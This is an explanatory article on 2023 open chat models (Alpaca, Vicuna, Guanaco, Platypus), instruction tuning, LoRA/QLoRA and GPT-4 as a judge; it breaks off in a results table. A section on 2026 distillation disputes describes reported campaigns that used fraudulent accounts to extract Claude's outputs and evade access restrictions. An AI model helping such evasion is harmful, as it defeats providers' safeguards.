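# Open instruction-tuned chat models (Alpaca, Vicuna, Platypus) and GPT-4 as the judge of instruction following

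## Chat models, instruction tuning and the problem of grading open answers

Alpaca, Vicuna and Platypus are chat assistants that university groups built in 2023 on top of language models from Meta. They were cheap to build. Stanford's Alpaca, the first of the three, cost less than $600 because its makers generated the training examples with an OpenAI model instead of hiring people to write them. Other groups followed within weeks, and it soon became hard to tell which of the new assistants handled ordinary requests best. Several of the builders used GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI offered at the time, to compare the assistants' replies. AlpacaEval grew out of this practice. It is a benchmark (a standard test with a public ranking) on which developers reported results through 2023 and 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced these assistants, but developers still use one model to grade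 another and still argue over what the grades measure.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

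The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, not yet to follow instructions.

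Such a model learns many facts, since predicting the next word often requires them, but it isn't trained to carry out requests. In an example from OpenAI's early work that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, someone asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible continuation, because the two requests could easily appear in the same list. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) reports that the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike described the same fault in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. A base model may still answer a question if it is worded differently. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:", "Charles" is a likely next token, because web text contains many questions followed by their answers. Newer base models still continue text where a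 reply is expected. On a University of New Mexico teaching page, both versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, receive a message from someone overwhelmed with work, and the base version simply continues the text.

Instruction tuning is the usual remedy. The developer takes a base model and trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The task is still next-token prediction, with one change in what counts as an error. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, string the instruction and the response together into one sequence of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, call the set of response tokens *Y*, and minimise the loss

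$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j\,:\,t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability that the model gives to a token, given everything before it. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.36, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that, about 1.02. If training lifts the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43.

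The instruction's tokens still influence every prediction as preceding text, but they don't count toward the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to write responses rather than instructions, which the base model wrote in the moon-landing case. In a conversation with several turns, only the assistant's turns count toward the loss. Wang and colleagues also put a marker at the end of every response so that the model learns where to stop.

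The loss falls as the model comes closer to reproducing the response in the training data, whether or not that response is true or useful. The quality of the model's answers therefore depends heavily on who wrote the training responses.

OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The chat model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the raters they employed preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained in both ways, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Developers in 2026 usually add another stage, training the model on mathematics and other problems whose answers a program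 can check.

A little extra training can make a large difference because, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The procedure used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves limited room for teaching the model anything new. If that is right, a short, cheap tuning run should change a model's manner much more than its knowledge. The cheap models of 2023 tested this, though not all of their makers saw it that way at the time.

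### Borrowed answers and an open base model

Good responses are expensive when people write them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs, and the first stage of tuning used about 13,000 prompts. Distillation avoids most of this labour. A stronger model, the teacher, writes the responses, and the developer trains another model, the student, on them. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not its weights, so anyone with a paid account can do it.

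By early 2023 OpenAI was selling access to several models suitable as teachers. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues used one of them to generate 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500. The practice spread quickly. Of the twelve public instruction datasets that Wang and colleagues compared later that year, seven contained text from language models, mostly OpenAI's, and people had written the responses in the other five. The two datasets that people had written from scratch for instruction tuning were smaller than Alpaca's, with about 15,000 and 35,000 examples. OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models, which Taori and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic use.

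A student also needs a good base model, which was harder for a university to get. Taori and colleagues name a strong base model and good instruction data as the two obstacles to doing such work on an academic budget. Meta removed the first obstacle in February 2023, when it released the four base models described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) to researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The models had between 7 and 65 billion weights, and Meta had trained them on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text, far more than was customary for models of that size. It did so for economic reasons, since a small model trained for longer costs more to make than its size would suggest but less to run afterwards. The 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and it ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

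No university group could easily have paid for this training itself. Training the 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, or roughly a million GPU-hours. Taori and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter model in three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Comparing models of different sizes exaggerates the gap, but it would still be very large for models of the same size.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of base model mattered by tuning four models of almost equal size on the same mixture of data, with the same method, and averaging their scores over six tests. OPT and Pythia, two other openly available models, scored 22.2 and 26.2. LLaMA scored 38.3, and its successor Llama 2, which Meta had trained on twice as many tokens, scored 45.7. Since only the base model varied, the difference came from pretraining. The low cost of Alpaca and similar models therefore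 covered only the last step, and Meta and OpenAI had paid for the earlier ones.

### Grading without an answer key

Some abilities are easy to test because a program can mark the answers against a key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from medicine to law. A request such as "write a travel post" has no key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, followed by an instruction to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A program could check whether the rewrite follows the letter rule. But two excellent posts about Hawaii might have hardly a phrase in common, so they can't be graded reliably by older automatic measures, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

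Tests with answer keys can also miss differences that users notice at once. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 percent and Alpaca-13B, the same model after instruction tuning, scored 48.1, though the two differ much more in conversation. Zheng and colleagues show why with a question about what happens to the money supply when the US central bank buys bonds. LLaMA-13B and the instruction-tuned Vicuna-13B both correctly answered that it increases, so a multiple-choice test with only that question would score them the same. When a follow-up question asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA listed an increase in the money supply three times, with small variations, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

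Researchers still treat asking people which answer they prefer as the standard, but Zheng and colleagues call it "exceptionally slow and costly". Their study used six models, which make fifteen pairs, and 80 questions. That requires 1,200 comparisons even if only one person judges each, and a seventh model would add another 480. The group recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, and collected around 3,000 votes. A developer choosing between twenty slightly different versions of a model cannot repeat this process every week.

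One way to get more human votes is to let the public cast them. Chatbot Arena, later renamed Arena, is a website where a visitor types any question, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote, so that reputation cannot sway the choice. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced it in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023 with a ranking from one week of voting, and within a month it had about 30,000 votes.

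To turn votes into a ranking, the site first borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that model A beats model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64 percent of the time. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, which suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years. A model with fixed weights does not improve between votes, so the adjustments only make its rating depend on the order of the votes. LMSYS, the research group that built both the site and Vicuna, had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models by December 2023, when its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of curve but fits all the votes at once. The ratings became much steadier. A later paper, *Chatbot Arena*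 (2024), reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. By April 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, had evaluated more than 400 models.

Arena became the standard for judging cheaper evaluation methods, although it has limits. Visitors ask whatever they like, nobody checks whether the answer they prefer is correct, and a new model can't be ranked until enough people have voted on it.

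An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares other models' answers, which removes the wait for human graders. In the simplest setup, a program sends the judge an instruction and two answers, asks which answer is better, and repeats this for a fixed list of instructions. Zheng and colleagues had reason to expect sensible verdicts from GPT-4, because models of its kind had been trained on human preferences. In their tests, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

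That figure is impressive, but it can hide factual errors, as the bond question shows. GPT-4 rightly preferred Vicuna's three paragraphs to LLaMA's repetitions, but it also described them as accurate. Vicuna had written that the central bank's purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when such purchases normally lower them. An economics student should catch that mistake. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that the better of two answers can still be wrong on the facts, even when GPT-4 calls it accurate. A model that learned to write fluently from another model's answers is the kind that might benefit from such oversights.

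A second worry is that GPT-4 may not be an independent judge. Many of the new assistants were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 is also an OpenAI model. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, these assistants have an advantage unrelated to how well they serve the user. Even so, according to Jurafsky and Martin, developers now use LLM judges more commonly than people for this kind of evaluation, often after comparing the judge with human experts on a small sample.

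### The order of events

The main models, the benchmarks and the first major correction to the scoring all appeared within thirteen months.

| Date | Release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca | Stanford researchers tune LLaMA on responses from an OpenAI model |
| 30 March 2023 | Vicuna | LMSYS tunes LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and asks GPT-4 to grade the result |
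| May 2023 | AlpacaEval | Stanford researchers publish an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge |
| June 2023 | MT-Bench | LMSYS publishes 80 two-turn questions and compares GPT-4's verdicts with those of people |
| August 2023 | Platypus | Researchers at Boston University tune Llama 2 on a curated set of mostly science and logic questions |
| April 2024 | Length control | AlpacaEval's makers correct its scores for the judge's preference for longer answers |

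## Alpaca and Vicuna: training on another model's answers

Alpaca and Vicuna are both versions of LLaMA tuned on text from OpenAI's models. Alpaca's makers had a model write both the requests and the answers, while Vicuna's makers collected conversations that people had already had with ChatGPT. The two kinds of data differ a good deal in length and variety. Both methods are still in use, and in 2026 they are at the centre of a dispute over who may copy whose model.

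### The Self-Instruct procedure

Alpaca's makers adapted a method published three months earlier in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to produce instruction data with almost no human writing, using only base GPT-3. A base model is better at continuing a list or pattern than at carrying out requests, so the method turns every task into text to continue.

It starts from a pool of 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote themselves. Each has an instruction and one worked example. In one of them the instruction is "Suggest a better and more professional rephrasing of the following sentence", the input is a blunt remark that a house is badly built, and the output gives the same warning politely. A program then repeats four steps:

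1. **Writing instructions.** The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It numbers them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and breaks off after "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, up to Task 15 at most.
2. **Sorting.** GPT-3 sees 31 labelled instructions and decides whether the new one is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative".
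3. **Writing examples.** For most tasks GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match. In the usual order it favoured one label: its examples for a grammar-checking task, for instance, were mostly sentences without mistakes.
4. **Filtering.** The program discards instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool, instructions that mention images or graphs, and examples with obvious faults, such as an output that repeats the input. The surviving instructions join the pool, and later prompts can draw on them.

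The test for near-duplicates uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both instructions in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two instructions. In its usual form the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where LCS(*a*, *b*) is the number of words in that shared series and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the instructions in words. A new instruction must score below 0.7 against everything in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". The instruction "Write a poem about the moon" shares five of its six words, scores 10/12 or 0.83, and fails. "Write a short story about the moon" shares four words and scores 8/13 or 0.62, so it passes. "Compose verses on the ocean" would pass too, although it asks for nearly the same thing as the original.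 The filter catches repeated wording much better than repeated ideas.

The procedure used GPT-3 to produce 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One generated task is to write a story with a person, an animal and an object, given a programmer called John, a dog and a laptop. In GPT-3's story, John hears a knock and opens the door to a dog, which jumps onto the couch next to the laptop. Other examples are much worse, such as a few lines of Python code in answer to "What is your salary?"

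One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58 percent, and all parts of the example were valid in 54 percent. Even the 54 percent may be too high, because the paper's list of valid examples includes directions for tying shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

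Training on this flawed material still helped a great deal. Tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on 119 standard language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human-written data, scored 40.8. These scores measure word overlap with reference answers. Untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, which lowers such a score heavily, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer of the right form and then end it.

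Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes and had people rate the answers. The ratings almost stopped improving beyond 16,000 instructions. In another experiment, they kept the instructions but had text-davinci-003, then the best of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, write new outputs. The model they trained on these did 10 percent better. GPT-3 had previously been trained on answers it wrote itself, so using a stronger model's answers turned the method into distillation.

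### Alpaca

Taori and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. According to Stanford's code repository, they kept the 175 seed tasks and simplified most of the rest of the procedure. They wrote a new prompt describing what the instructions should be like, which makes sense because the model could follow instructions. The model generated 20 instructions per request. They also stopped treating classification tasks separately and generated one example for each instruction instead of two or three.

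The result was 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about one cent each. Self-Instruct cost about $600 and yielded more examples, so the total saving isn't large, although Taori and colleagues describe it as significant. Alpaca's answers are, however, roughly twice as long as Self-Instruct's.

About 40 percent of the examples have an input, such as an article to summarise. The group put every example into a fixed template, which opens with a sentence introducing the instruction and then gives each part under its own heading. They trained on the data three times in batches of 128 examples, making about 1,200 weight updates. The maximum length was 512 tokens per example. This run took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

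Five of Alpaca's authors, all students, compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They used requests from a set of 252 that Wang and colleagues had written for Self-Instruct, covering things like email, social media and office software. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The result surprised Alpaca's makers and helped make the model famous, but it is weaker evidence that the two models are equal than it looks. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 58 percent. The judges had also built Alpaca, although the blinding limits how much that could matter. A more serious problem is that the requests were easy, and a test that both models pass comfortably can't show which one is stronger. The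 Vicuna Team (2023) pointed out that the best chatbots could answer these requests so well that people had trouble telling the chatbots apart.

When Taori and colleagues used Alpaca more freely, they found that it invented facts and seemed to do so more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. It could also write polished text in support of false claims. Its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short, which is consistent with Alpaca having learned that model's style more completely than its knowledge. The group later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

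### Errors in the 52,000 examples

Stanford had published the data, so volunteers could inspect it and start a corrected version called AlpacaDataCleaned. According to SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned*, a listing of the project, the faults included made-up facts, several instructions merged into one, empty outputs and wrong answers. *Donkii* (2023), a study of automatic error detection, describes the corrections as a mixture of manual work and rules. A rule can find an empty output but not a factual error such as a wrong capital city.

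Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *CoachLM*, had 6,000 of the examples read by 17 professional language experts, who found shortcomings in 46.8 percent. The experts used nine criteria, ranging from safety and correctness to richness of detail and a warm tone, so an accurate but dry answer could count as deficient. For the same reason, the figure can't be compared directly with the 54 percent of fully valid examples in Self-Instruct, even though the two look consistent.

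The experts rewrote about 2,300 examples, less than 5 percent of the full dataset. When Liu and colleagues put these back into the dataset and trained a new model on it, its win rates improved by 8.4 percent on average. The audit took 129 person-days. At that pace, checking all 52,000 examples would take about 1,100 person-days, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, and Alpaca's data was cheap partly because nobody had to do this work.

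To automate the job, Liu and colleagues at Huawei trained a model on the experts' revisions and had it rewrite the rest. By their measure, the share of high-quality examples rose from 17.7 to 78.9 percent. *AlpaGasus* (2023) describes a simpler approach, discarding bad examples. ChatGPT scored every example from 0 to 5, and the model was trained only on the roughly 9,000 that scored above a threshold. According to Liu and colleagues, it beat the original Alpaca. It was relatively weak at programming, however, because the filter had removed a large share of the coding examples.

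This matches what Wang and colleagues found with GPT-3, where adding instructions beyond 16,000 made little difference. Most of Alpaca's 52,000 examples were probably unnecessary, as long as the rest still covered every kind of task.

### Vicuna

The Vicuna Team gathered about 70,000 existing ChatGPT conversations, so it didn't need to generate any training data. Users had shared the conversations on a public website through ShareGPT, which *Phoenix* (2023), a paper on another chat model from that spring, describes as a Chrome extension.

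The pages were in HTML, the code browsers use to display pages. The team converted them back to markdown, the plain-text notation ChatGPT uses to mark headings, lists and program code. Without this step, the student would have learned to fill its answers with HTML tags. The team also removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations and cut long ones into segments that fit the model's length limit.

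Vicuna's training code extends Alpaca's, which was written for single questions and answers, to handle whole conversations. As in other instruction tuning, only the chatbot's turns count toward the loss. Alpaca's data has no second turns, so nothing in it shows how to respond when a user says "make it shorter" or asks what a word in the last answer meant.

The Vicuna team raised the maximum text length from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which required more memory. The model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so four times as many tokens means about sixteen times as many pairs. The team used two known techniques to limit memory use. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results during training and recalculates them when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. Flash attention processes the pairs in small blocks, so the GPU never has to store all of them at once.

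The team trained Vicuna on spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount and can take back at any moment. A program called SkyPilot restarted the run after each interruption and moved it to another data centre zone if necessary. This cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from about $1,000 to $300, and the 7-billion-parameter model from $500 to $140. Training took a day on eight GPUs.

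The Vicuna team announced that its model had reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, a figure based on GPT-4's grades that the team itself called "non-scientific". The team also acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, couldn't be relied on for accurate facts, and sometimes misidentified itself. The last fault isn't surprising, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies in 70,000 conversations.

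### Invented requests and real ones

The table compares the two recipes. The average lengths come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which measured a public copy of the ShareGPT data with 94,145 conversations. Vicuna's own selection was never made public, so its averages may differ somewhat.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requests | text-davinci-003, prompted with human-written examples | ChatGPT users |
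| Source of the answers | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
| Amount of data | 52,000 single exchanges | about 70,000 conversations |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average request | 20 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Average answer | 65 tokens | 348 tokens |
| Maximum length in training | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Cost of data | under $500 | none listed |
| Cost of training | under $100 (7B) | about $140 (7B) or $300 (13B) |

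The ShareGPT and Alpaca datasets differ more in the length of their examples than in the number. A typical ShareGPT conversation contains about 1,200 tokens of answers, nearly twenty times as much as an Alpaca example. ShareGPT users paste in a draft letter or broken code and ask for help with it, while text-davinci-003 mostly invented short, self-contained tasks. However, a model can be told to cover many subjects evenly, whereas users who share their conversations are self-selected and may well prefer to post answers that impressed or amused them. ShareGPT includes 41 languages, but over 92 percent of its turns are in English.

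To get a more ordinary sample, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of the English conversations, 62 percent of the opening requests were for creative writing or help with writing, and under 7 percent were for programming. The average request was 296 tokens long.

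They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of this collection, uncleaned, using Vicuna's code and settings. GPT-4 graded the model's answers on MT-Bench and gave them an average of 6.35 out of 10. Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant built on the same base model, got 6.26, and GPT-3.5 got 7.94. The small gap between the first two is weak evidence that the tuned model is better, especially since an OpenAI model graded a model trained on OpenAI models' answers. Still, ordinary people's unsorted conversations were enough to bring a small model about level with Meta's professionally tuned assistant on this test.

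Such collections keep changing as the chatbots that supply the answers change. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms. Its average answer is 1,115 tokens long, more than three times ShareGPT's average and seventeen times Alpaca's. A student model trained on it would learn a much wordier style.

Zhao and colleagues also asked users for explicit consent twice before they could type a message. ShareGPT's users had chosen to make their conversations public, but there is no sign that they expected a research group to train a chatbot on them. The Vicuna Team said it had no plan to release its dataset, but this made little practical difference because *Phoenix* reports that others could already download ShareGPT conversations from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Researchers were still training on them two years later. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper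 on learning from unreliable conversation data, includes about 90,000 of them and notes that ShareGPT has since closed the interface through which people collected them.

### What the low price left out

The prices of Alpaca and Vicuna don't include LLaMA's pretraining. According to the Vicuna Team's announcement, Meta spent 82,000 GPU-hours pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 135,000 pretraining the 13-billion-parameter one.

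Pretraining a model of the same size as Alpaca took 82,000 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 GPU-hours used to tune Alpaca. Taori and colleagues' figures imply a price of at most a little over $4 per GPU-hour. At that price, pretraining would have cost around $340,000. This covers only the final run, not salaries, data preparation or failed experiments.

The prices also exclude the cost of developing the teacher models. Stanford paid OpenAI only per token for the finished model's output. The Vicuna Team paid OpenAI nothing for its data, since ChatGPT's users had produced the conversations and OpenAI had paid to run the model.

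### Licences and the dispute over distillation

LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms of use restricted both Alpaca and Vicuna to non-commercial use. Taori and colleagues said they also restricted Alpaca because they hadn't designed adequate safety measures. They held back Alpaca's weights at first and asked Meta for guidance. The Vicuna Team released Vicuna's weights along with the code, and asked people to report any violation of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms or ShareGPT's privacy practices.

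Terms of use are a contract between a company and its customers. Stanford's group was a customer and sent its requests directly to OpenAI. The Vicuna Team collected text that other people had obtained from ChatGPT, so it is less clear how far OpenAI's terms could bind the team. In 2023 this question had little practical importance, because both groups openly described what they had done and neither was selling anything.

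By 2026, training on another model's answers had caused conflict between companies, and then between governments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer commercially in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The smallest of these sets was about three times the size of Alpaca's dataset, and the largest about 250 times.

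Alpaca's makers wanted answers to everyday requests, while the campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on programming, software tool use and reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed answer, which gives a student model an example of how to reach the answer. Others had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

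Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and points out that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to competitors using the method to acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost, and it thinks the copies are unlikely to retain safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the alleged violation as one of corporate law, but Anthropic's own post refers to its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

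The accusation is detailed, but outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic has described its evidence without publishing it. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data that in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved as a result. Anthropic says the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no figure.

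In response, the company has built classifiers that detect large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, tightened checks on educational and research accounts, and begun sharing what it finds with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. If a university group repeated the Alpaca project with Claude today, it would send thousands of near-identical prompts from an academic account, which would resemble the activity these systems are meant to detect.

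Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, reported in September that the United States had accused Chinese firms of "aggressively" copying leading American models. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

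Chinese developers haven't all behaved alike. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who rely on Chinese open models to build their products. This is a different kind of borrowing, because the Chinese developers publish those models' weights for others to use.

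Blocking accounts may not be enough. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Martindale writes that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent people from buying conversations from third parties. Vicuna's makers also got their data from third parties, but ShareGPT's users had posted it for free.

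## Guanaco and Platypus: small adapters, curated data and merging

Alpaca and Vicuna were cheap to train, but each needed a server with eight GPUs and a supply of answers from OpenAI's models. Guanaco, which a University of Washington group released in May 2023, and Platypus, which a Boston University group released that August, needed less hardware and fewer of those answers. Both groups trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and took most of their questions from people. The Washington group had GPT-4 and human judges compare Guanaco's answers with those of other chatbots, while the Boston group relied on multiple-choice tests with an answer key.

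### Training a small addition to a frozen model

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal representation of the text. Ordinary tuning adjusts every number in them, which takes far more memory than running the model because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Tuning LLaMA-65B this way takes more than 780 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of at least ten of the GPUs that Alpaca's makers used.

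Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each matrix *W* frozen and learning a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses a small rank *r* and a constant *α* that controls the strength of the correction. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together form the LoRA adapter.

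With a rank of 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. If *B* contains 1, 2 and 0, and *A* contains 3, 1 and 4, the product is

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 4 \\ 6 & 2 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row. A correction of rank 16 is the sum of sixteen such tables, which allows much more variety. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a size found in LLaMA-13B, has 26.2 million weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 81,920 weights each, or 163,840 together, which is 0.6 percent of the original.

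Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can either add the correction to *W*, which keeps the model's original size and speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the memory needed to tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, each tuned version took up 35 megabytes of storage instead of 350 gigabytes.

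The method works only if a useful correction can be this simple. Hu and colleagues guessed that it could be, and a rank of one or two was enough on their GPT-3 tasks. Those tasks were narrow, such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries, but the result fits the hypothesis that tuning mostly changes a model's style.

### Storing the frozen weights in four bits

Even with LoRA, the frozen model has to fit in memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-65B takes up about 130 gigabytes. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values.

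Their program splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so all of them lie between −1 and 1. It then records which of 16 fixed levels is nearest. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25 and gets the level closest to that. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so the group placed the levels close together near zero and further apart towards the ends so that each level represents about the same number of weights.

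The program also has to store the largest value in each block, which at 32 bits per block adds half a bit per weight. Compressing these values too reduces the addition to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 gigabytes on the 65-billion-parameter model. When a calculation uses a matrix, the program converts it back to 16 bits. Training changes only the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. The run fits on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

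Rounding this coarse loses information, but the adapter seems to make up for it. Dettmers and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on two datasets, using LoRA throughout, and the average MMLU score was 53.1 percent with 4-bit storage and 53.0 percent with 16-bit storage. They had to put adapters on every linear layer, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. The adapters' rank made little difference. They acknowledge that they didn't establish whether QLoRA matches ordinary tuning of all the weights at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

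### Guanaco before two sets of judges

The group used QLoRA to train more than 1,000 models, and the best were the Guanaco family. Guanaco's training data came from OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations written by volunteers under guidelines that forbade the use of GPT models. Where a conversation had several replies, the group kept the one that people had ranked highest, which left about 9,000 examples. Training the 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours on one professional GPU, and the 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a consumer GPU.

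GPT-4 first scored each model's answers to the Vicuna team's 80 questions out of ten, alongside ChatGPT's answers. Guanaco-65B earned 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's total. The same base model, tuned the same way on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, earned 70.7 percent. The data must account for most of that gap, although Alpaca's short answers may have lowered its score, because GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores. The order of the answers also affected the results. The 99.3 percent is the average of 101.9 percent, when GPT-4 read Guanaco-65B's answer first, and 96.7 percent, when it read ChatGPT's first.

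A score of eight out of ten is hard to interpret across such different questions, so the group also ran two tournaments of direct comparisons, in which the judge picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged one tournament. In the other, three workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each pair of answers. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, with ranks in brackets.

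| Model | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
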